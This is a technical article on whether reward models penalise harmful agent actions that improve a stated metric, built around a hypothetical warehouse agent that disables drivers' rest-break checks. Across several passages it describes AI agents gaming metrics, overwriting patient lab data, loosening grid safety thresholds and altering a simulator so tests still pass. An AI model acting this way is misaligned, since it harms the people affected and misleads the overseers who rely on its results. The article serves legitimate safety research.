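# Do learned reward models reject harmful actions that raise the measured objective?

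## What reward models are and what it means for one to reject an action

A reward model is a trained model that scores an AI system's output, which may be an answer to a question or, increasingly, the record of a whole task the system worked through with software tools. Developers use the scores to train the system or to choose among its outputs. The practice spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a chatbot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People judge samples of a model's output, developers fit a reward model that imitates those judgments, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model until its outputs score well. The system that produces the outputs is called the policy.

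An agent, meaning a policy that acts in the world, usually has a metric to improve, and sometimes the quickest way to improve it harms someone. The reward model may give such an action a low score because of the harm, or a high score because the metric improved.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI agent runs dispatch for a warehouse, and the owner judges it by the share of orders that ship on time. Action A rearranges the loading schedule within the rules, and 84% of orders ship on time. Action B disables the software check that makes drivers take their rest breaks, and 97% ship on time. Given the records of both actions, a reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.3.

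### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data are comparisons. A labeler sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To turn such picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a strength equal to the exponential of its score and sets its chance of winning to its share of the total strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works this through to the form that everyone uses:

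$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the warehouse example, B scores 0.3 higher than A, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the reward model predicts that a labeler would prefer the schedule with the disabled rest-break check about 57 times in 100.

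A score from such a model has meaning only relative to another score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. So neither a score of 1.3 nor a negative score shows on its own whether an action is good or bad.

Training then minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

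averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose a labeler looked at both warehouse records and chose A. With the present scores the loss is about 0.85, and training pushes A's score up and B's down. Had the model given B a score of 4.0, the loss would be about 3.05 and the push stronger. But suppose the labeler chose B, perhaps because 97% looked better than 84%. Then the loss is about 0.55, and training widens B's lead. No term in the formula stands for harm. Harm affects the score only so far as it affected what the labelers picked.

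A reward model is usually a language model with one added layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a dataset of 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted the choices of a group left out of training with about 70% accuracy, roughly as well as one labeler predicts another.

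The labeling instructions in that project matter more here than the accuracy figures. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, for instance because a user had asked for something potentially harmful, the researchers prioritized helpfulness in training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. This was in 2022, and developers may no longer do it, but it shows how a reward model can be trained to favor results over safety without any mathematical error.

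A single score also doesn't show what contributed to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the limits of Bradley-Terry models that they collapse every quality of a response into one score, so safety and usefulness have to trade off against each other within it. B's lead of 0.3 could come from a model that took off nothing for the disabled check, or from one that took off 0.5 for it and added 0.8 for thirteen extra points of punctuality. These faults need different remedies. We can't tell which one is present from the two scores alone, but we can with a four-cell test, which varies the harm and the gain separately.

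### Judges, rubrics and step-by-step scores

Many reward models now don't have the special output layer. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, and it counts as a reward model once its grades are used for training or selection. Judges may grade outputs one at a time or pick the better of two. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains agents using the language model Qwen3.8-27B as a judge, which classes each trajectory (the full record of an agent's steps) as safe or unsafe. A separate reward covers usefulness, and an agent gets the maximum reward only if it stays safe and does the legitimate part of the task. Under this scheme, B's 97% could not by itself earn the maximum reward, provided that the judge recognised the disabled check as unsafe.

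A rubric judge works from a list of criteria written by people or by a model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write criteria for each prompt and another to judge by them. Anybody can read the list and see what counts. But a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a fluent critique and a misleading score, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. If the warehouse rubric covers punctuality, cost and clear reporting but not drivers' rest, B will probably score very well.

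Process reward models score each step of a piece of work, while outcome reward models score the whole. In principle, process reward models suit the warehouse case because the harm sits in one identifiable step, but a lot depends on what the step labels mean. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that mark whether a step is correct in itself from labels that estimate how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer. Most of these models grade mathematics, where a step that helps reach the right answer is seldom harmful. In the warehouse, if "97% on time" is the right answer, the second kind of label would rate disabling the check highly because that step gets the agent to the target.

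### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Because only the order of the scores matters, best-of-n always picks B over A when they are the two candidates, even though the reward model gave B just a 57% chance of being the labeler's choice.

The other main use is to train the policy. The training algorithm raises the average score of the policy's outputs and usually charges a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point. In the plain version of the objective in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the quantity to maximise is

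$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over the policy's own outputs $y$ to prompts $x$, where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A short calculation shows that the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of B against A by $e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$. Take $\beta = 0.1$, an invented value like the others. The factor is then $e^3$, about 20. An agent that used to choose B once for every twenty times it chose A would end up choosing them about equally often. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but that is the direction in which it pushes, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the push much harder.

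### Two proxies, one on top of the other

The warehouse example has two proxies, which are measures used in place of the real goal. The stated metric is the on-time share named in the task, and the learned score is the reward model's output. The owner presumably wants orders to arrive and also wants drivers to stay awake.

The stated metric does not measure how the result is achieved. This is common in developers' tests of agents. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) criticises general agent benchmarks for counting a run as a success if it completes the goal, whatever methods the agent used. B therefore games the stated metric, and we can tell this without a reward model.

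A learned score could repair the gap. Labelers can dislike a disabled safety check without anyone having written a rule about rest breaks, and the reward model can pick up their dislike. Casper and colleagues count this among the real advantages of RLHF, since a reward learned from people can be harder to game than a formula written by hand. (Reward hacking is the usual name for such gaming: getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.)

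The same paper gives the reason for doubt. A reward model learns from human approval, and what people approve of can differ from what is good, especially when they cannot see everything. In one experiment the paper cites, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the labelers could not tell this apart from reaching for it. A warehouse labeler who reads "on-time shipping rose to 97%" and never opens the system log is in the same position. That labeler will reasonably prefer B, and the reward model will learn to score B higher.

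The definition of a reward model does not determine whether an action gets a higher learned score for improving the stated metric even when the means are harmful, so this has to be tested.

### Rejecting, refusing, and two places for the harm

A reward model rejects a harmful action when it scores that action below an available safe alternative. If it scores the harmful action at least as high, or passes it as acceptable, that is a false acceptance. With A at 1.0 and B at 1.3, the warehouse model has falsely accepted B. Had it given B 0.7, it would have rejected B, though only narrowly, with a predicted preference of 0.43 for the dangerous schedule. (The literature also uses "rejected" for the response that lost a comparison in the training data. That is a label from people and tells you nothing about what the reward model does.)

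A policy refuses when it declines to do what someone asked, which is different from a reward model rejecting an action. An agent may decline to touch the rest-break check even if its reward model would have scored B higher, and the reverse can also happen.

The standard safety tests for reward models also use refusals, which adds to the confusion. *RewardBench* (2024) and *RM-Bench* (2024) both pair harmful prompts, such as a question about how to make a bomb, with one response that refuses and one that complies. The reward model passes if it scores the refusal higher. Both benchmarks also include harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, for which the helpful answer should score higher. These tests are sensible, but in the dangerous cases the harm lies in the request. The warehouse owner's request is harmless, so refusing to ship orders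 would be a bad answer, and the harm comes only from the means the agent picks. A reward model could therefore pass every bomb question and still score B higher.

Researchers who study agents already recognise harmful means to a harmless end as a category. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the common pattern as one where the agent nominally fulfils its stated objective but violates implicit constraints along the way. The closest published work to the warehouse example is *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40 scenarios where an agent has an ordinary job, a set of rules and a performance target. In one of them, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30, plus 25 whose lab results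 fall just outside the limit. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 treated those 25 results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them. The benchmark's scoring rubric rates disabling safety systems that protect real-world assets, which is very close to action B, at 4 out of 5 for severity.

Li and colleagues found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% across twelve models acting as policies. They also asked each model to grade its own violating runs. Grok-4.20, which had the highest violation rate, committed violations in 49 of its 78 valid runs, but as a judge it marked 46 of those 49 as unethical. The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, still marked 14 of its 23 violating runs as unethical. A model's bad behaviour as an agent is therefore poor evidence that it would approve of that behaviour when asked to score it.

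This check does not show that reward models handle such cases well. The judges used a rubric that explicitly assigns a score of 3 or more for putting the target above the constraints, and they graded each run alone, with no safe alternative for comparison. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons gets no such instruction, and the experiment did not test whether one would rank A above B.

### The 2021 proposal

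*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes the research problem behind this question. Its section on proxy gaming gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The faulty measure in that case was the game's own score, but the paper also considers measures that are themselves neural networks. If one network defines what counts as good and another must maximise it, the second has an incentive to find and exploit the first network's errors, much as an attacker looks for inputs that fool an image classifier. The paper calls for learned reward functions that withstand this kind of search, and urges researchers to "regularly test them for exploitable loopholes".

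They did not single out harmful actions that raise a stated metric, which are one of several kinds of loophole. This kind is awkward because no attacker has to construct it. Ordinary pressure to ship on time is enough to lead an agent to the rest-break check.

Later work has often tested the policy rather than the reward model. *CheatBench* (2026) acknowledges that learned reward models share the weakness of other proxies, and that optimising their predictions too hard can make results worse as judged by a stronger reference model. But its experiments place agents in environments where they could cheat, for example by opening a file that is off limits, and record whether they do. They measure the policy's behaviour, not the score a reward model would have given it.

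## What theory says about maximising an imperfect score

Theorists have tried to work out when maximising a flawed score, the danger Hendrycks and colleagues described, leads to bad results. Their models contain two functions. The true reward represents what people want, and nobody can write it down in full. The proxy reward is the function the optimiser maximises. In the warehouse, the proxy can be either the on-time share or the learned score.

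### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In symbols, there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

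where $J$ is the average reward that a policy earns. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. The pair only has to exist. Training may be very unlikely to move from one policy to the other.

An agent that always takes action A earns a learned score of 1.0, and one that always disables the rest-break check (action B) earns 1.3. If A is truly better, the reward model is hackable. Any false acceptance in which the harmful action scores strictly higher also makes the reward model hackable.

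The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true reward of 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for each of the other rooms. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen then earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both. Switching to the attic raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this proxy is hackable.

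Now suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. It still leaves out a room the owner values, but no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. To gain a point of proxy reward, the robot has to clean one more of the two counted rooms. The most it can give up in exchange is the kitchen, which is worth one point of true reward, so the true reward stays the same at worst.

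The rough rule Skalse and colleagues draw from such cases is that a score can leave things out if, together, they matter less than any single thing it includes. The on-time share fails this rule because it leaves out whether drivers are awake, which matters more than whether they arrive on time.

The robot's good result depends on it choosing its rooms without randomness. If it can choose at random, the same proxy becomes hackable. For example, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails, its proxy reward rises to 0.5 on average while its true reward falls to 0.5.

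A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives them all the same score and so is useless. To see why, consider an agent that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy otherwise. Its average reward changes in proportion to $\lambda$, so such mixtures can reach any level of reward between the two. Any other policy matches one mixture on the true reward and one on the proxy. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. A harder proof in the paper extends this result to policies that choose afresh at each step. The result also holds among only those policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. But for any finite list of genuinely different policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

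Language models sample their outputs at random, and training adjusts the probabilities by small amounts, so the unfavourable case applies to them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

That conclusion does not distinguish a reward model with one trivial mistake from one that gives a high score whenever a safety check is disabled, since both are hackable. The paper calls its definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts cases where excellent behaviour gets a low score, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which an optimiser would seldom find.

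### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the reason people pick a proxy at all, which is that it tracks the real goal under ordinary behaviour. They fix a base policy to represent that behaviour. It could be normal human driving, or a chatbot before RLHF. A proxy $\tilde R$ then qualifies as a reasonable one if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

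$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ and $\mu$ are the average proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Their traffic simulation illustrates this. A few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, the true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp stayed stuck, and the true reward was about 25 times worse than under ordinary driving. People hardly ever stop on a ramp forever, so the link between speed and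 commute time in their driving was no evidence that the proxy would work in that case.

This definition fits reward models better than hackability does, because it allows for a proxy that is good enough. The same paper uses it to derive a way to limit the damage by keeping the policy close to the base policy. However, the definition compares whole policies by their average reward, so it does not determine whether a reward model accepts one particular harmful action. An agent that occasionally disables a safety check but runs the rest of the warehouse very well could beat the base policy on average true reward and so not count as hacking.

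We also learn very little about rare actions from the correlation. If the base policy disables the rest-break check once in a thousand runs, those runs contribute very little to $r$ unless their rewards are extreme, so the reward model could give them almost any score.

### Low error and large losses

A developer might hope that a reward model with very small errors leaves little to exploit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that it need not. They take the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ of the reward model over the base policy's own outputs, which are also the usual material for training a reward model. Then they ask about regret, the gap in true reward between a good comparison policy and the output that best-of-n selects. Their upper bound has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, because more samples give more chances of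 drawing something good. The other is

$$\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

and it grows with $n$, because more samples also give more chances of drawing something the reward model overrates. The paper constructs cases in which the regret really does grow at about this rate.

The paper also proves that every method of selecting outputs with an imperfect score, not only best-of-n, has regret of at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases. The quantity $C$ is large when the base policy seldom produces the outputs that the comparison policy favours. These results concern selection among samples and don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

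A calculation with invented numbers makes the mechanism plain. Suppose that 0.5% of the actions an agent samples are harmful, that the reward model scores each of these above every safe action, and that the samples are independent. Best-of-n then picks a harmful action whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.995^{\,n}$$

Suppose each safe action has a true reward of 0.9 and a learned score of 0.9, and each harmful action has a true reward of 0 and a learned score of 1.

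| Samples (n) | Chance of picking a harmful action | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.55 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.07 |

This reward model has a mean squared error of only 0.005, and its accuracy would also look excellent. If two actions are drawn at random, one will be harmful and the other safe about 1% of the time. A reward model that ranked all other pairs correctly would therefore score 99% on a random test, but it would still pick a harmful action nine times out of ten at $n = 500$. In practice nobody would notice the 1% error, because labelers disagree with one another far more often than that.

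This result depends heavily on the assumption that harmful actions outscore every safe one. If only a tenth of them did, and the rest scored below the safe actions, the chance of selecting a harmful action at $n = 500$ would be 22%. If harmful actions beat the typical safe action but lose to the best safe ones, drawing more samples can lower the chance of selecting a harmful action, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of the best safe actions. The risk depends on which actions score highest, while average accuracy mostly reflects the middle of the score range.

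### Which errors matter during training

Training a policy is different from selecting among its outputs, because the policy changes as it goes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training, the standard family of methods, which raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest version of their model, the strength of an output $y$ (its logit, which the policy converts into a probability) grows at the rate

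$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $V$ the average score. An output therefore gains ground quickly if it scores well and is already common.

The error that leads to reward hacking is scoring a bad output above the best one, as when the bad action B scores 1.3 and the best action A scores 1.0.

A bad output can also do harm with a middling score. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B 0.7, correctly ranking B below A. At the start of training the agent chooses A 1% of the time and B 30% of the time, and otherwise does nothing useful and scores 0. The average score is 0.22. B's strength then grows at $0.30 \times 0.48 = 0.144$ and A's at $0.01 \times 0.78 = 0.0078$, about eighteen times more slowly. Training pushes the agent towards the disabled rest-break check even though the reward model ranks the two actions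 correctly. Shang and colleagues call this stalling, and prove that it can last arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. A chatbot that stalls on a mediocre answer wastes computing time, but an agent with access to real equipment could keep taking the harmful action for a long time.

Other errors make little difference. If a wrong score lies below the policy's starting average, training usually makes that output less likely, so it hardly matters whether a dangerous action gets −3 or −10. Wrong scores for very improbable outputs also have a negligible effect, at least for a while. The proof covers a fixed length of training, and the threshold for "very improbable" shrinks exponentially as that length grows. Best-of-n, by contrast, finds a one-in-two-hundred action as soon as someone draws enough samples.

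A reward model that scores a mediocre output too low can train a better policy than an accurate reward model can. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. With accurate scores, the policy concentrated its probability on the mediocre output and stayed there. When the mediocre output instead had a false score of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

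The theory assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Even without these assumptions, the damage an error does probably depends on the policy being trained as well as on the reward model. In the paper's experiments with real language models, ranking accuracy correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how much the models improved.

### Limited optimisation

Theorems about the maximum of an imperfect score may overstate the danger, because developers don't optimise that far. They stop training at some point, penalise drift from the starting model and draw a finite number of samples.

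Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a case where resources are limited and the proxy omits some features that people care about. In their model, maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this result concerns only the long run and gives no rate of decline, and that the lowest possible value may be tolerable.

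His example has two goods, $x$ and $y$, which we can read as punctuality and drivers' rest. True value is $x + y$, neither good can fall below 0, and resources impose the limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising the proxy, $x$ alone, leads to $y = 0$ and $x \approx 4.25$. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the warehouse started with 3 of each good, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

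Neth then states that maximising the proxy must leave things worse than they are today if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Drivers' rest plausibly meets this condition, since no level of punctuality makes up for drivers who never sleep. So Neth's objection weakens the general theorem but gives little reassurance about serious harms.

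*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar mixed result. It proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent maximising a fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are built to generalise. The paper relaxes this assumption only partly. It also proves "Goldilocks' Law", which states that with some suitable proxy and the right amount of optimisation, an agent can do better than the starting point. The theorem doesn't give the developer a way to find that amount. Experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) are consistent with this result, since the potential gain from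 stopping early increased as the proxy and the true reward differed more.

How much optimisation is too much also depends on how often the agent proposes the harmful action before any selection. At a rate of 0.5%, it takes a hundred samples to reach a 39% chance of harm. At 62.8%, the violation rate of the worst agent that Li and colleagues tested, two samples are enough for an 86% chance if the reward model prefers the violation.

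### What the theorems leave open

All of these results take the reward model's errors as given. Huang and colleagues summarise the errors in a single number, and Shang and colleagues need the true reward to classify an error. Skalse and colleagues show that a learned reward almost certainly ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but their proof doesn't show how to find a pair that involves a disabled rest-break check.

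*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining where the errors fall. Its hypothesis is that a single score gives very different behaviours the same value, and that strong optimisation then moves the policy into regions that the reward model rarely saw in training. This is plausible, and it suggests looking at rare actions first. But it is unproven, and it doesn't predict whether a given reward model will reject overwriting a lab result but accept disabling an alarm.

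Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer who foresaw this could penalise it, but nobody can list every failure in advance. No theorem shows whether an existing reward model would already penalise loosening the thresholds.

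## How test cases are built, and results on written answers

A researcher can test whether a reward model penalises a loosened safety threshold by giving it an example and checking the score. A fair test needs careful design, because a reward model can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to harm.

### What a valid test case needs

A valid case has five ingredients, and the warehouse example can supply them all:

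1. A task with a stated metric. The owner wants a larger share of orders to ship on time.
2. A safe action. Action A rearranges the loading schedule, and 84% of orders ship on time.
3. A harmful action that does better on the metric. Action B disables the rest-break check and reaches 97%.
4. Evidence of the harm that the reward model can see. The record has to contain the command that disabled the check as well as the final report on punctuality.
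5. A gold label, meaning a trusted verdict on which action is better, with a figure for how often the people who gave it agreed.

If the harmful action scored worse on the metric, a reward model that tracked only punctuality would pass the test. If the record omitted the command, the reward model would fail for lack of information, like the labelers who judged the robotic hand from flat images.

The agreement figure matters because a benchmark can't be more reliable than its labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced RewardBench, put the ceiling on accuracy in older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the labelers disagreed so often. A rough calculation with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers shows the effect. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better and that each labeler independently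 picks it with probability $p$. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. A perfect reward model would then disagree with a single labeler's verdict 16% of the time, and nobody could tell those misses from real faults.

Test builders can avoid much of this disagreement by planting an exploit whose use a program can check. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number puzzle in which the agent can access both its solution and the test that checks it. If the agent replaces the test with one that always passes, a program can detect the change by comparing the file with the original. The paper also cites ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which draw out verifiable exploits in coding and tool use. A simulated warehouse could do the same by logging whether the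 rest-break check is on. The program only establishes what the agent did, so people still have to decide whether it was harmful. That is easy when drivers go without sleep and harder when a stock count is skipped.

### Varying the harm and the metric separately

Actions A and B differ in both harm and punctuality, so separating the two effects takes four records of the same task. The scores below are invented to illustrate the design.

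| | 84% on time | 97% on time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest breaks enforced | 1.0 (action A) | 1.9 |
| Rest-break check disabled | −0.8 | 1.3 (action B) |

The top right cell could describe an agent that found a second loading dock, and the bottom left cell could describe an agent that disabled the check on a day when the conveyor belt broke.

Each column holds a pair that differs only in harm, and this reward model scores the less harmful option higher in both (1.0 against −0.8, and 1.9 against 1.3). A benchmark made of such pairs would give it a perfect score. Yet it scores B above A, and an agent usually has to choose between those two. An agent that could reach 97% with rest breaks enforced would have little reason to tamper with the check.

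The penalty for harm is 1.8 points when the metric is low and 0.6 when it is high. If the penalty had stayed at 1.8, B would have scored 0.1 and the model would have rejected it easily. So this reward model detects the harm, and its usual penalty is large enough, but a high metric cancels most of that penalty.

Other faults produce the same scores for A and B. A reward model that ignored the rest-break check would give 1.0 and 1.3 in both rows. One that subtracted a flat 0.5 for disabling the check would give 1.0 and 1.8 in the top row, and 0.5 and 1.3 in the bottom row. The first model has to learn that disabling the check is bad, and the second has to learn a larger penalty. The model whose penalty shrinks may already have been trained on plenty of disabled checks, but it probably lacks examples where a harmful action with excellent results ranks below a safe one with ordinary results.

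All four records must answer the same prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another. If the judge picks a winner without giving scores, the tester can run every pair many times and compare the win rates. The records must also be believable. If someone changes the final figure from 97% to 84% without updating the shipping log to match, the reward model may give the record a lower score because of the contradiction.

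### Measures

The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the safe action higher, where guessing would get 50%. Some tests instead set one good response against three bad ones and require it to outscore all of them. This lowers the guessing rate to 25%, and a single misranking fails the whole test case. If a reward model ranks the good response above each bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes only 73% of these cases. The format also changes real results substantially. On the safety part of RMB, a reward-model benchmark, *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that the small judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 78.4% on pairs and 61.5% in the best-of-n format.

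A tie between A and B counts as a false acceptance, because equal scores don't train the agent to avoid B. Reward models can also make the opposite mistake and give different scores to answers that deserve the same one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right answers. This would be worth checking in the warehouse too. If two harmless schedules differ by 2 points because one agent wrote a neater report, a penalty of 0.6 for disabling a safety check will often be too small to change the ranking. Tests of judges may skip this check. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) has judges choose one best response on *RewardBench 2* and leaves out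 the questions with several right answers.

A benchmark should report the score for its worst category as well as the average, because a reward model can have a high average and still do badly in one category. For example, a model that rejects every fraud but accepts every case of disabling a safety check might average 90% if most of the cases are about fraud.

Results also need to include the rate of wrongly rejected safe actions alongside the rate of false acceptances. A reward model that rejected any action with an on-time share above 90% would never accept B, but it would also steer agents away from the safe option of a second loading dock.

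### Length, tone and the wording of refusals

A reward model may prefer the right answer because of something other than the harm in the wrong one, and the best-known example is length. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote the right answers and an early version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 407.1 for machine-generated step-by-step solutions. A reward model that favored short answers could therefore score well on these pairs without evaluating the mathematics, and one that favored long answers could score badly even if it could detect every mathematical error.

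*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds a benchmark, PreferenceHack, from confounders of this sort. Each test pairs a right answer with a wrong one that GPT-4o-mini has made longer, reformatted as a structured list or given a more positive tone, while keeping the error. The reward model passes if it still scores the right answer higher. Three sets of pairs use text and three use descriptions of images. Each set has 80 examples for adapting the reward model and 920 for testing it. PreferenceHack compares only two opposite corners of the four cells, a plain right answer and an embellished wrong one. When a reward model fails, we can't tell whether it missed the error or detected it but gave the embellishment more weight.

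Tests about harm need to take special care with refusal wording, because the standard test pair for a dangerous request treats the refusal as correct, and refusals tend to sound alike. A reward model could therefore learn to reward apologetic wording with little regard to whether the request is dangerous. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation in *HARVE*. On the hard version of RM-Bench, eight open reward models scored the refusal higher in 88.6% to 98.4% of the cases where refusing was right. Where answering was right, they scored the answer higher in only 44.6% to 86.0% of cases, and three of the eight performed at about chance. RM-Bench also varies the style of its answers, which may account for part of the gap.

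A reward model that simply favors refusals could do well on some tests. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, keeps only the pairs from one safety dataset where the preferred response won for being safer, and leaves out those where it won for not refusing. That selection suits the paper's aim of checking whether its model orders responses by severity.

In the warehouse test, a tester can add the same sentence to both records, such as "I have put driver safety first." The sentence is false in record B. If adding it closes the gap between the two scores, the reward model is responding to the wording.

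### Which tests predict behavior under optimisation

A benchmark is useful to a developer if its scores predict what happens when someone optimises against the reward model. Kim and colleagues studied whether they do, using 14 reward models and 500 mathematics problems. Anybody can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the true reward is known.

They had a policy write 1,024 answers to each problem and applied best-of-n with each reward model. As $n$ grows, the selected answers move further from what the policy would ordinarily write. At each distance $x$, one fitted curve $f(x)$ gives the true reward of the selected answers and another, $g(x)$, gives their learned score. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

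$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the greatest distance reached. A value near 0 means that the learned score keeps tracking the truth. Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model takes over 500,000 model runs, so a cheap test that predicts it would be valuable.

Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for such a test. For six of them, the table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that the test score accounts for. One policy specialised in mathematics and the other was a general chatbot.

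| Right answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$, mathematics policy | $r^2$, general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by the early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, by a person | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restylings of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
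| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

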